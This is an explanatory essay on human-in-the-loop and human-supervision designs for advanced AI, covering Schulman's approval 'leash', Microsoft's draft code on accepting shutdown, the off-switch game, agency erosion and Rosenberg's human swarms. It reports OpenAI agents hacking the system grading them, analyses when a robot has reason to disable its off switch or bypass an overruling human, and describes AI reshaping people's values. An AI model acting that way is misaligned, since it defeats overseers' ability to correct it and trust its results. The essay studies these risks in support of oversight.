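# Human-in-the-loop designs for advanced AI and the problem of reflecting human values

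## What a human in the loop is and what it means to reflect human values

In a human-in-the-loop design, an AI system cannot complete an action or a decision without a person's input. The phrase predates the current generation of AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields: aviation, where an operator had to keep an automated system from doing unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise the consequential act; and machine learning, where people supply the feedback from which a model learns. All three meanings now apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps.

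Some designers want to keep people at the centre of AI systems far more capable than today's. They hope such a system will reflect human values because humans make its decisions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "in the loop" and "human values" mean, and people use both phrases loosely.

### In, on and out of the loop

A program that pays a household's bills can involve the householder to different degrees. If it fills in each payment but can't send it until the householder taps "approve", the householder is in the loop. If it sends a notice on Monday and pays on Wednesday unless the householder cancels, the householder is on the loop, which means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If it pays without giving anyone a chance to stop it, the householder is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) drew the same three-way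 division for robotic weapons, from those that fire only on a human command to those that choose a target and fire with no human input.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind, not just degree. Their causal test is what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision comes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation treats this difference as a single step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the householder spent a week in hospital with the phone switched off, the bill-payer would pay nothing that week at level 5, but would pay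 the bills anyway at level 6.

The same test applies to a person who watches and lets everything through. They are in the loop if the system needs their sign-off, even if they give it routinely, and on the loop if their silence doesn't change the output. Baum and Laux add that a watcher on the loop is still useful if they would have caught a bad output. One person can also hold several positions at once, so whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation for each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in.

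None of these labels guarantees meaningful oversight. Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. Similarly, someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judging anything is in the loop by definition but, on Baum and Laux's account, oversees nothing. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

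### Where people enter an AI system

Approving a payment is only one way a person can act on an AI system. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's whole life, from requirements and design through to operation and governance. Four kinds of involvement matter most for the question of values, each usually handled by different people: choosing the system's aims, rating its outputs in training, approving its individual actions and monitoring it in use.

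An AI system gets its aims from a specification, which may be a goal, a set of rules, or a large collection of ratings and approvals. Companies now write part of it down. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a written standard that its models should follow along with instructions from the company, developers and users, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. The people who choose these aims act long before any particular decision, so they can shape thousands of decisions that they will never see. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop only if they can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits they set; otherwise it is ordinary design.

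Developers use human ratings during training. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, usually paid contractors, compare a model's outputs and mark which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts a score for any output. They then adjust the original model to produce outputs that score highly. The raters are no longer involved when people use the system, and tracing a given answer back to a given comparison is very hard.

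Papers often don't report how many raters they used. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Only 29 gave the size of the rater pool, which was usually fewer than 100 people. Some of the papers used other language models as the raters, which removes people from this step entirely.

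Most people now picture a human in the loop as someone who approves single actions, because AI agents ask for approval while they work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person is usually the user, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to guard against the way the agent finishes it. Monitoring is a different role from approval. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. That person may watch live, with the power to intervene at once, or read the logs at the end of the week, when they can change only later decisions.

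A company whose contractors rated outputs a year ago and a company whose users approve every action can both claim, with some justification, to have humans in the loop. But the first system was shaped by the contractors' judgements while users guide the second, and there is no particular reason to expect the two groups to agree.

### Preference, value and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of options, as shown by what they say or choose. A value is what the person believes is important, which may differ from the preference they state on a given day. Welfare is how well the person's life goes.

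A nurse is on her sofa at midnight after a double shift. A video app offers another clip and she taps it, as she has tapped the last twenty. Her behaviour reveals a preference for watching more. But she values her patients, and if the ward rang for someone to cover the early shift, she would think she ought to go. Eight hours' sleep would do her more good than either the clip or the shift. An AI assistant that served her preference would queue the next clip, one that served her value would put the ward's call through, and one that served her welfare would silence the phone.

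*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists more problems with relying on people's choices and preferences. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these preferences are malicious. People who have had little tend to adapt and ask for little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would keep them deprived.

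Inferring a person's aims from their behaviour is also technically difficult. Any behaviour is consistent with many different sets of aims, so the inference requires an assumption about how rational the person is. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the way preferences combine values with other signals, so that an addict's craving is mistaken for an authentic wish.

One possible fix is to use idealised values, which are the values people would hold if they were better informed and had reflected longer. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and finds two problems with it. First, the designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. Second, a rational and informed person may still want to hurt someone.

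Another approach is to define values more tightly, so that researchers can ask about them directly. Klingefjord and colleagues borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because it expresses something the person cherishes.

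Much of the technical literature skips this step. In the sample that Smart and colleagues read, 79% of papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this reliance on preferences "preferentist" and argues against treating preferences as basic. The 82% probably overstates how common the practice is, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which concern training on human preferences or feedback. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues searched a general database and reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), and they also found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow.

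### Following people and aiming at the good

"Reflecting human values" combines two questions: whether the system follows the people who direct it, and whether their goals are good. The answers can differ. Suppose a husband uses the bill-payer to move money into an account that his wife does not know about. The program carries out his instruction exactly and he approves every transfer, so the human-in-the-loop design works as intended while helping him cheat her.

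Klingefjord and colleagues describe a case in which nobody intends harm. A political campaigner asks an AI system to win votes for a party, and the system faithfully does so. Competition from rival campaigns makes its messages so persuasive that they erode the public's ability to reason together.

OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even where some people would disagree with the result. It reasons that a company that trained models to decide which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would be judging morality for everyone. Anthropic wants its models to act according to good values and not to undermine appropriate human oversight. It lists these as separate requirements, which implies that they can conflict.

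Gabriel uses an old philosophical argument that facts about what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because in any given case people could be mistaken. Observing people more closely therefore will not settle what is good. He also doubts that engineers can first build a system that can follow any values and choose the values later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which suits moral theories in which the right act is the one that maximises something, such as total happiness. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain acts even when they would increase that total.

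A human in the loop primarily ties a system's actions to someone's will. This makes the actions good only if that person's will is good, or if letting people direct their own affairs is itself a large part of what is good. OpenAI's appeal to human autonomy relies on the second condition.

### Reliability and validity

Any design that relies on people's judgements needs a way to draw them out, such as a survey, a vote or a discussion. Researchers call this elicitation. It is a kind of measurement, so it can go wrong in the same ways as other measurements.

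Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is perfectly reliable but has poor validity as a measure of weight. A 70-kilo man will see 72 every time he steps on it, so repeating the measurement will not expose the error. To find it, he needs a different scale that he has reason to trust. Validity also depends on how the measurement is used. If he only wants to know whether he has lost a kilo since January, the heavy scale is good enough because the error cancels out.

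We have no trusted measure of human values to check a group's answer against. If a group gives the same answer on Monday and on Thursday, the procedure is reliable over those few days, but the answer may still not reflect what its members consider important.

The survey by Smart and colleagues is itself an example, since two of its authors read each paper and their agreement is a test of reliability. The researchers report agreement of around 85% overall, although the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, so the figure of 82% is fairly reliable. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as fixed should be given little weight. Even full agreement would not show that the questions were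 the right ones to ask, and the researchers say they do not claim to have built an objective survey.

### Four positions

Four positions differ on how an advanced AI system should come to reflect human values. The first keeps people as supervisors who approve or refuse the system's actions and can halt it. The second makes a group's joint judgement the system's decision. One example is a human swarm, a networked group that steers towards one answer in real time as each member sees and responds to where the others are pulling. Advocates of the third, idealised values, doubt that people as they are will specify good aims, so they would have the system aim at what people would value if they were better informed and had reflected for longer. The fourth takes the values from a public process. In Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, members of the public submit statements about how a model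 should behave and vote on one another's, and the statements with the broadest support become the model's principles.

They disagree about whether ordinary people, asked today, can specify values worth following, and about who those people should be. They also disagree about whether a person whose approval a system requires really decides anything when the system is faster and better informed. When many people take part, a further question is whether their answers stay stable long enough to combine, and whether the result of a voting rule, a swarm or a discussion reflects the group's views or is a product of the procedure itself.

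## The case for keeping human decision-makers at the centre

Supporters of human supervision want people to approve or refuse an AI system's actions and to be able to halt it. Some would have a person sign off on every important action, while others care mainly that somebody can stop the system once it is running.

### Proposals for keeping people in charge

An early statement of this case is *AI in the Loop* (2022), a conference announcement from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Faculty there disliked the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggested to them a technology that runs almost by itself and consults a person now and then. They preferred "AI in the loop", in which people stay in charge and use AI as a tool. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and one of the conference's hosts, contrasted a system that makes the diagnosis with a doctor who has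 a useful AI assistant. He wanted human control to be the default, with autonomous systems used only rarely and in special circumstances.

This is easy to accept while the doctor is better than the assistant. Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, looked further ahead in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that powerful AIs would basically do what people intend, and still found the future unsettling. Once AI outperforms people at nearly every job, companies will have strong economic reasons to let it make their decisions. AI managers would think faster than human ones and wouldn't need the same pay or motivation. He thought armies and governments might also let AI make their decisions.

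Schulman's answer was a "leash" that would require the AI to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "okay". The AI might have to teach them the background first, and even quiz them to check that they understood it. Someone would have to define "consequential", and Schulman suggested large transactions and actions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them. He thought developers could start at once, because an assistant that asks before spending its user's money or handing over a password also protects against phishing.

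The leash relies on the AI to enforce it, so it helps people stay in charge of AI that already follows instructions but offers little defence against AI that doesn't. It also uses a lot of human attention. If a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are consequential, and each of those takes half an hour to explain, the company needs fifty hours of careful human attention every day, which a competitor without a leash doesn't need.

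*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) also proposed limiting the AI's scope. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, and by superintelligence he means AI that goes far beyond human performance. His "humanist" version would be extremely capable, but mostly within particular fields such as medicine or energy, and with real restrictions on its autonomy. He expects a set of narrower systems to be easier to contain (secure and control) and align (make them "care" enough about people not to harm them). A system that keeps improving would have to be contained and aligned continually, and he writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee its safety.

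In September 2026 Microsoft began to turn this idea into rules by releasing a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft requires Microsoft's models to respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stay within their authorised scope. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail at a task rather than break a rule to finish it, and should not hide its reasoning from reviewers. Microsoft has not yet trained any current model on the code, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

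Schulman's leash puts a person in the loop for each important action. The control requirements in Microsoft's draft code are closer to keeping people on the loop, since they mostly ensure that someone can step in. "Human control" under the draft also includes a good deal of control by Microsoft. The code outranks the policies of businesses that build products on Microsoft's models, and those policies outrank users' instructions. Neither the businesses nor the users can switch off the control requirements.

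Suleyman also thinks that control depends on what developers teach a model about itself. In a Reuters interview in Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he argued that Claude will be much harder to shut down or control if Anthropic trains it to think that its welfare may matter. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Microsoft and Anthropic both want people to be able to correct their models, so they disagree partly about which training will produce a model that accepts correction.

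### The arguments for supervision

The most familiar argument is that people catch errors. An AI system can go wrong in ways its developers did not foresee, and someone with the power to block its actions can prevent the damage. Digital Trends reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents recently hacked into the system grading their performance without being asked to. A supervisor who had anticipated this could have stopped it.

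But the supervisor has to recognise the error, and this gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are. In his own essay, Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system solved 85% of the difficult diagnostic cases published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solve about 20% at most. If a doctor and the system disagreed about one of those cases, the system would more likely be right.

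Another argument is that someone has to answer for what a system does. Microsoft describes accountability as the bedrock of the six ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2018. Under this principle, people must effectively oversee machines, and those who design and operate them must remain accountable to everyone else. If an AI system refuses a widow her pension, she needs to be able to reach someone who can explain the decision and correct it if it is wrong.

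But this doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Suleyman has compared AI developers with carmakers that have to deal with defective vehicles, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’ Could Make*. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even though none of its employees is in the car. Adding an approver can make accountability worse if the pension office then blames a junior clerk for approving a decision she had no way to check.

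People also need to be able to revise the aims they have given a system, because they can't write down everything they want in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to the incompleteness of contracts. Suppose a care home tells its scheduling system to minimise missed doses of medicine, and the system starts waking residents at five in the morning. A manager who can change the instruction will soon do so. People also change their minds about what is important, and a system that nobody could correct would keep following values its owners had given up. These are strong reasons to give people the power to correct a system, which a person on the loop can have, but weaker reasons to require human approval of each action.

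Finally, some supporters think that human agency, people's ability to direct their own lives and societies, is worth keeping for its own sake. Altman said people should not "have agency taken away". Suleyman hopes that restrictions on AI will leave room for people "to keep improving, engaging and trying". For example, a father might want to plan his daughter's wedding party himself even if an AI would do it better.

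This argument, unlike the one about errors, still holds when AI has become the better judge. But following it then means accepting worse decisions than AI would make, and the difference grows as AI improves. Few patients would accept a wrong diagnosis so that their doctor could go on exercising judgement. The argument is more convincing for choices about how to live or how a country should govern itself, where making the choice is part of what people care about.

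### The pressure to remove people

Schulman expected a lot of pressure to take humans out of the loop, because keeping them there slows things down. Suleyman describes a similar collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely than those who accept limits. He thinks solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. Altman said that profit is not a sufficient reason to hand control from people to AI, but a company that agrees may still lose business to one that doesn't.

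A law that required human approval would remove the competitive disadvantage, at least where governments could enforce it. But Schulman thought regulation would create the most serious flaw in his own proposal. His example was the New York subway, whose trains still have conductors because, he said, their union lobbied for them. Workers in every occupation could ask for similar protection. Regulators might then stop AI from doing things it should be able to do, and the public would lose many of its benefits.

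### Using AI to help people judge AI

People who supervise an AI system that knows more than they do will need help. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to provide it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several methods. In one, an AI critic looks for flaws in another model's output. In another, AI systems debate a question and a person judges the debate. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once an AI points it out, even if they could not have found it alone.

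One line of this work relies on complementarity, the idea that people and AI make different mistakes and so can do better together than either does alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this idea on fact-checking AI outputs in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used an AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, and the combination did better than either alone.

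They also gave people an AI assistant for the fact-checking, and it made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. This raises a concern about Schulman's leash, in which the AI that needs approval also explains the case for giving it. A designer who wanted independent judgement might do better to have the AI present the evidence and let the person reach a conclusion.

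The gains look much smaller on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), simply combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. The people were right and the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added only about 9 points. The researchers still regard complementarity as a promising approach. But their result limits the argument that people catch errors, because people can help only where they are right and the machine is wrong, and someone has to identify those cases.

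Questions of value may differ from questions of fact because something is a human value only if people hold it, whereas the boiling point of water does not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, even an AI that was better than people at every factual question would have to learn about their values from them. The argument supports consulting people at some stage, though not necessarily about each decision. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what people would say without asking them.

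### The off-switch game

Supervision also depends on whether the machine allows it. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it might have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what the person wants would give the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot's designers have built it to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

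Suppose a robot gardener is deciding whether to cut down its owner's old apple tree. It estimates a 0.6 probability that she would be glad of the extra light, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she loves the tree, in which case losing it would be worth −20. If the robot cuts the tree down without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. The robot should ask, because if she always gives the right answer, it will cut the tree down only when she would be glad, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

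Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is rational, waiting for her decision is never worse in expectation than acting alone or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad. Write U for the value of the action to her and Δ for the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option. Then:

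Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

The first term, 6 for the apple tree, is the benefit the robot would miss by doing nothing. The second, 8, is the harm it would risk by acting. The advantage of asking is the smaller of the two.

Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which is better than doing nothing only if e is below about 0.43.

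She can be wrong this often and still be worth asking because the robot is so unsure about the tree. Suppose the robot is also considering mowing the lawn, and there is a 0.95 probability that she would be pleased (+10) and a 0.05 probability that she is growing wildflowers there (−20). Mowing without asking has an expected value of 8.5, and asking first has an expected value of 9.5 − 10.5e, so she is worth asking only if e is below about 0.095.

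| How the owner answers | Value of asking about the tree | Value of asking about the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Tosses a coin | −1 | 4.25 |
| Approves everything | −2 | 8.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| *Robot's best option without asking* | *0 (do nothing)* | *8.5 (mow)* |

If the owner is wrong a fifth of the time, the robot should ask about the tree but mow the lawn without asking. An owner who approves everything adds nothing in either case, because the result is the same as if the robot had acted without asking. The formal argument for deferring to people therefore does not support a design in which they approve everything automatically.

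Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a starker example, an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For adults, they use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

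Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast this probability rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and she is good at telling better actions from worse ones. The second is large when the robot has a strong view and she often overrules it. A confident robot thus has a reason to bypass a person who often overrules it, unless her interventions are accurate.

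A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' calculations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer, but uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified also made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the researchers expect incentives for oversight to be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

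The model assumes that the human has settled preferences, even if she can't write them down, that she is at least roughly rational, and that she understands the proposal well enough for her decision to depend on its value to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the robot would do for any belief it might hold and any pattern of human error, and called the original model's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

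In the original game, the owner's decision is also the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. The robot gardener might look through the owner's photographs for pictures of the tree instead of asking her.

The game also takes her preferences as the standard. If she would be delighted to see her neighbour's tree come down, the robot will ask, get permission and cut it down. The theorem applies to a robot whose objective is her benefit, but developers don't write such an objective into today's language models, so the theorem can't guarantee that these models will defer. Microsoft's draft code instead requires a model to accept shutdown however good it estimates its action to be. This would deal with the overconfident gardener,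 if Microsoft can train a model to follow the rule reliably.

### Following people's intentions while eroding their agency

A system could accept every correction and still leave people with less control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make this argument about AI that does what people intend. They object that most work on safe AI treats human intentions as a fixed starting point, even though the AI can influence those intentions.

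Imagine a town council that uses an AI system to prepare its budget. In the first year the system offers six plans, and the councillors argue about them. The system learns which kinds of plan they choose, and by the fifth year it offers only one, which they sincerely approve with little discussion. The system has always done what they wanted, and no budget has passed without their vote. But they have stopped considering alternatives, and if the system failed they might struggle to write a budget themselves.

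Mitelut and colleagues hold that people have agency only if they can predict what their actions will lead to and can change the world. People can lose both abilities while still feeling in control. They also make the stronger claim that systems which try to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reduce human agency, even if those systems never seek power, because the simplest way to satisfy people can be to narrow or change what they want.

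To illustrate this, they simulated simple AI agents that learn from experience and recommend actions to people. Small biases in the recommendations grew over time. When the AI could affect the simulated people's values, it drastically changed their goals, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These simple simulations show that the process can happen under their assumptions, but not how often it happens to real people, who may get bored with the recommendations or talk to someone who disagrees.

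Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, so that an AI system can't trade it away for other things people want. They also suggest fixed limits on how far AI may influence people's values. A defender of human supervision could answer that people want to keep their agency, so a system that really followed their intentions would preserve it, but Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and reject it.

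Schulman's leash would help the councillors to some extent, because they would have to understand each budget before passing it, but they would learn about it from the system that wrote it. Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people will be able to foresee how very capable AI will affect their agency in the long term, and they conclude that AI systems must increasingly make that assessment. They even consider it possible that an AI that chose people's goals would be safer than one that followed the goals people had chosen. Most supporters of human supervision would not go that far, since deciding what to aim for is a large part of the agency they want to protect.

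## The case for making a group of people the decision-maker

Louis Rosenberg would use software to connect a large group of people and make their joint answer the decision, instead of having people only approve or refuse what a machine proposes. Rosenberg (2016) introduced the method in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I.* He now describes his goal as "collective superintelligence", a group that solves problems better than any person or AI taking part in it.

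Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI in 2014 and heads it. On its page *Unleashing Collective Superintelligence*, the company offers its Thinkscape software to businesses and a related project to defence agencies. Rosenberg therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, and he and his colleagues wrote much of the research on the tools.

### Rosenberg's argument

In *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind*, Rosenberg compares the first sentient AI to an alien intelligence, though one from a research lab, and sees no reason to expect its interests to match ours. In a talk reported in Startland News' *TEDxKC speaker Louis Rosenberg* (2017), he predicted that such an AI would have its own values and morals, and would put its own interests first if it behaved anything like people.

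AI developers hope to prevent this by giving their systems good values. In a 2023 essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg welcomed two such efforts: Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, and OpenAI's Superalignment project. But he worried that they could create a false sense of security, because nobody can predict how well they will work in the long term. He would rather start with people, who already have values, than build a mind and then try to instil values in it. If a connected group of people is the more capable mind, their values will enter every decision it makes.

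Rosenberg (2015), in *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence*, called human swarming "a safer form of A.I." and thought that a swarm, however intelligent, was "highly likely to be aligned with humanity". He accepted that nobody could stop researchers from building AI that rivals people, but hoped swarms would keep people a step ahead of it.

Rosenberg (2025) also argues in *Collective Superintelligence* that once AI seems to know more and analyse better than employees do, managers will tend to hand it important decisions, including ones that call for human values. Schulman had the same fear about companies, but his leash would slow down any company that used it. The most attractive part of Rosenberg's proposal is that even a company that cared only about results would have a reason to keep people involved, if a connected group really made better decisions than AI alone.

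A swarm also gives its members a bigger role than a supervisor has. They produce the answer themselves, so they can't slip into approving whatever a machine proposes.

### How honeybees choose a home

Rosenberg modelled his swarms on honeybees choosing a nest. In spring, part of a colony leaves the hive with its queen to find a new home. Scouts search an area of about 30 square miles and find dozens of possible sites. A scout that finds a promising hollow tree returns and performs a waggle dance to show other scouts where it is. The better the site seems to her, the more intensely she dances. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, most of the bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one. The swarm as a whole therefore compares sites that few of its bees have compared individually.

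The dancers form competing camps. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* sets out a standard model of what happens next. Let xᵢ be the share of scouts committed to site i, and u the share who are uncommitted. Then:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢu − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵢu − Σⱼ≠ᵢ σⱼxᵢxⱼ

The camp gains scouts who discover the site for themselves (the first term) and loses those who give up on it (the second). It also gains scouts that its dancers recruit (the third) and loses those that rival camps inhibit (the last). The rates γ, α, ρ and σ depend on how good the sites are. Inhibition works through a stop signal, which a scout may give to a bee dancing for a different site. A dancer that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again.

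Stop signals help honeybee swarms break deadlocks. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) studied this process in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. In their model, bees facing two sites agreed on one only when the camps dancing for each site could silence each other, according to National Geographic's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*. Suppose two equally good sites have 40 and 30 dancers, and another 30 scouts are uncommitted. In the model, each camp silences the same number of the other's dancers, say six, which leaves 34 and 24. If twelve uncommitted scouts then join the camps in proportion to their size, seven go to the larger and five to the smaller. That makes 41 and 29 dancers, so the lead grows from ten to twelve.

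The swarm decides when enough scouts gather at one site. Live Science's *Bees Form Better Democracy* puts the threshold at about 15 bees, usually reached after no more than 16 hours of dancing. The scouts then signal the rest of the swarm to warm up their flight muscles. Rosenberg, citing the biologist Thomas Seeley, says bees make the best choice more than 80% of the time.

### The puck and the magnets

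In the first version of Rosenberg's system, people pull a puck across a screen. Suppose fifty villagers log in to decide how to spend a £20,000 bequest. Each sees the question, a set of options and a puck in the middle. The options can come from whoever asks the question or from the villagers.

Each villager controls a graphical magnet with a mouse or a finger. The magnet's position sets the direction of the pull, which gets stronger as the magnet gets closer to the puck's rim. The software gives the puck a simulated mass, damping and friction, so it moves like a physical object pulled by fifty people at once. Everyone watches it move and can respond. A villager whose favourite is losing might switch to her second choice, or pull away from an option she dislikes. A pull towards one option also holds the puck back from competing ones, which is Rosenberg's substitute for the stop signal.

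Rosenberg and Willcox explain in *Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* that the puck keeps moving, so a magnet left alone falls behind and its pull weakens. Members have to keep renewing their support or lose their influence, much as scout bees have to keep dancing.

According to *Artificial Swarm Intelligence* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2019), the software also tracks how members change their pull in response to others, every 250 milliseconds. An algorithm uses these changes to infer how strong each member's conviction is, and weights their contributions accordingly. Two members pulling equally hard in opposite directions therefore may not cancel each other out.

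The group typically has 60 seconds to reach an answer. If it fails, Rosenberg and Willcox take this as a sign of low conviction and recommend rewording the question. If it succeeds, the software calculates a "Brainpower" score between 0 and 1 from how quickly the members converged and how closely they aligned.

Rosenberg and Willcox think a swarm works better than a survey because people are bad at reporting their feelings, and one person's seven out of ten may be another's nine. A swarm tracks what people do instead. It also takes into account how strongly they feel, which an ordinary vote ignores. If thirty villagers slightly prefer a new bench and twenty badly need a wheelchair ramp, a vote would choose the bench, but a swarm might choose the ramp.

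### Many small conversations

Rosenberg acknowledges that the puck works best for narrow tasks such as estimates and multiple-choice questions. Harder problems need discussion, which doesn't work well in large groups. In an hour, six people can each speak for ten minutes, but a hundred people get only 36 seconds each. Rosenberg says a real conversation works best with about four to seven people.

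His conversational version, which he and his colleagues first described in 2023, divides a large group into subgroups of about this size, so a thousand people might become 200 groups of five. Since nobody can follow two conversations at once, the software links the subgroups by adding an AI agent to each. This "surrogate" agent, which runs on a large language model, follows the discussion, picks out the main points and sends them to agents in other subgroups. Those agents then raise the points in the first person, as if they were members.

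Suppose a retired driver in one subgroup says the village needs a Sunday bus because people without cars can't reach the weekend clinic. A minute later, the agent in another subgroup might raise the same point, and the villagers there could take it up or dispute it. The agent adjusts its wording and emphasis to convey how strongly people felt in the first subgroup. In an essay for Big Think, Rosenberg writes that the system selects the points most likely to challenge each subgroup.

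Surrogates are supposed to pass on only what people have said. Rosenberg has also added "contributor" agents, which supply facts and arguments that a subgroup has not yet considered. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of up to 250 people have used such systems by text, voice or video.

This structure deals with some common problems of meetings. A loud or senior person can directly dominate only one subgroup. The first idea raised in an ordinary meeting often shapes the rest of the discussion, but here each of the fourteen subgroups starts with its own idea, and these ideas then have to compete.

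### Values going in and decisions coming out

Rosenberg argues that a swarm's decisions reflect people's values because those values go into it. But the same people with the same wishes can get different results from different procedures.

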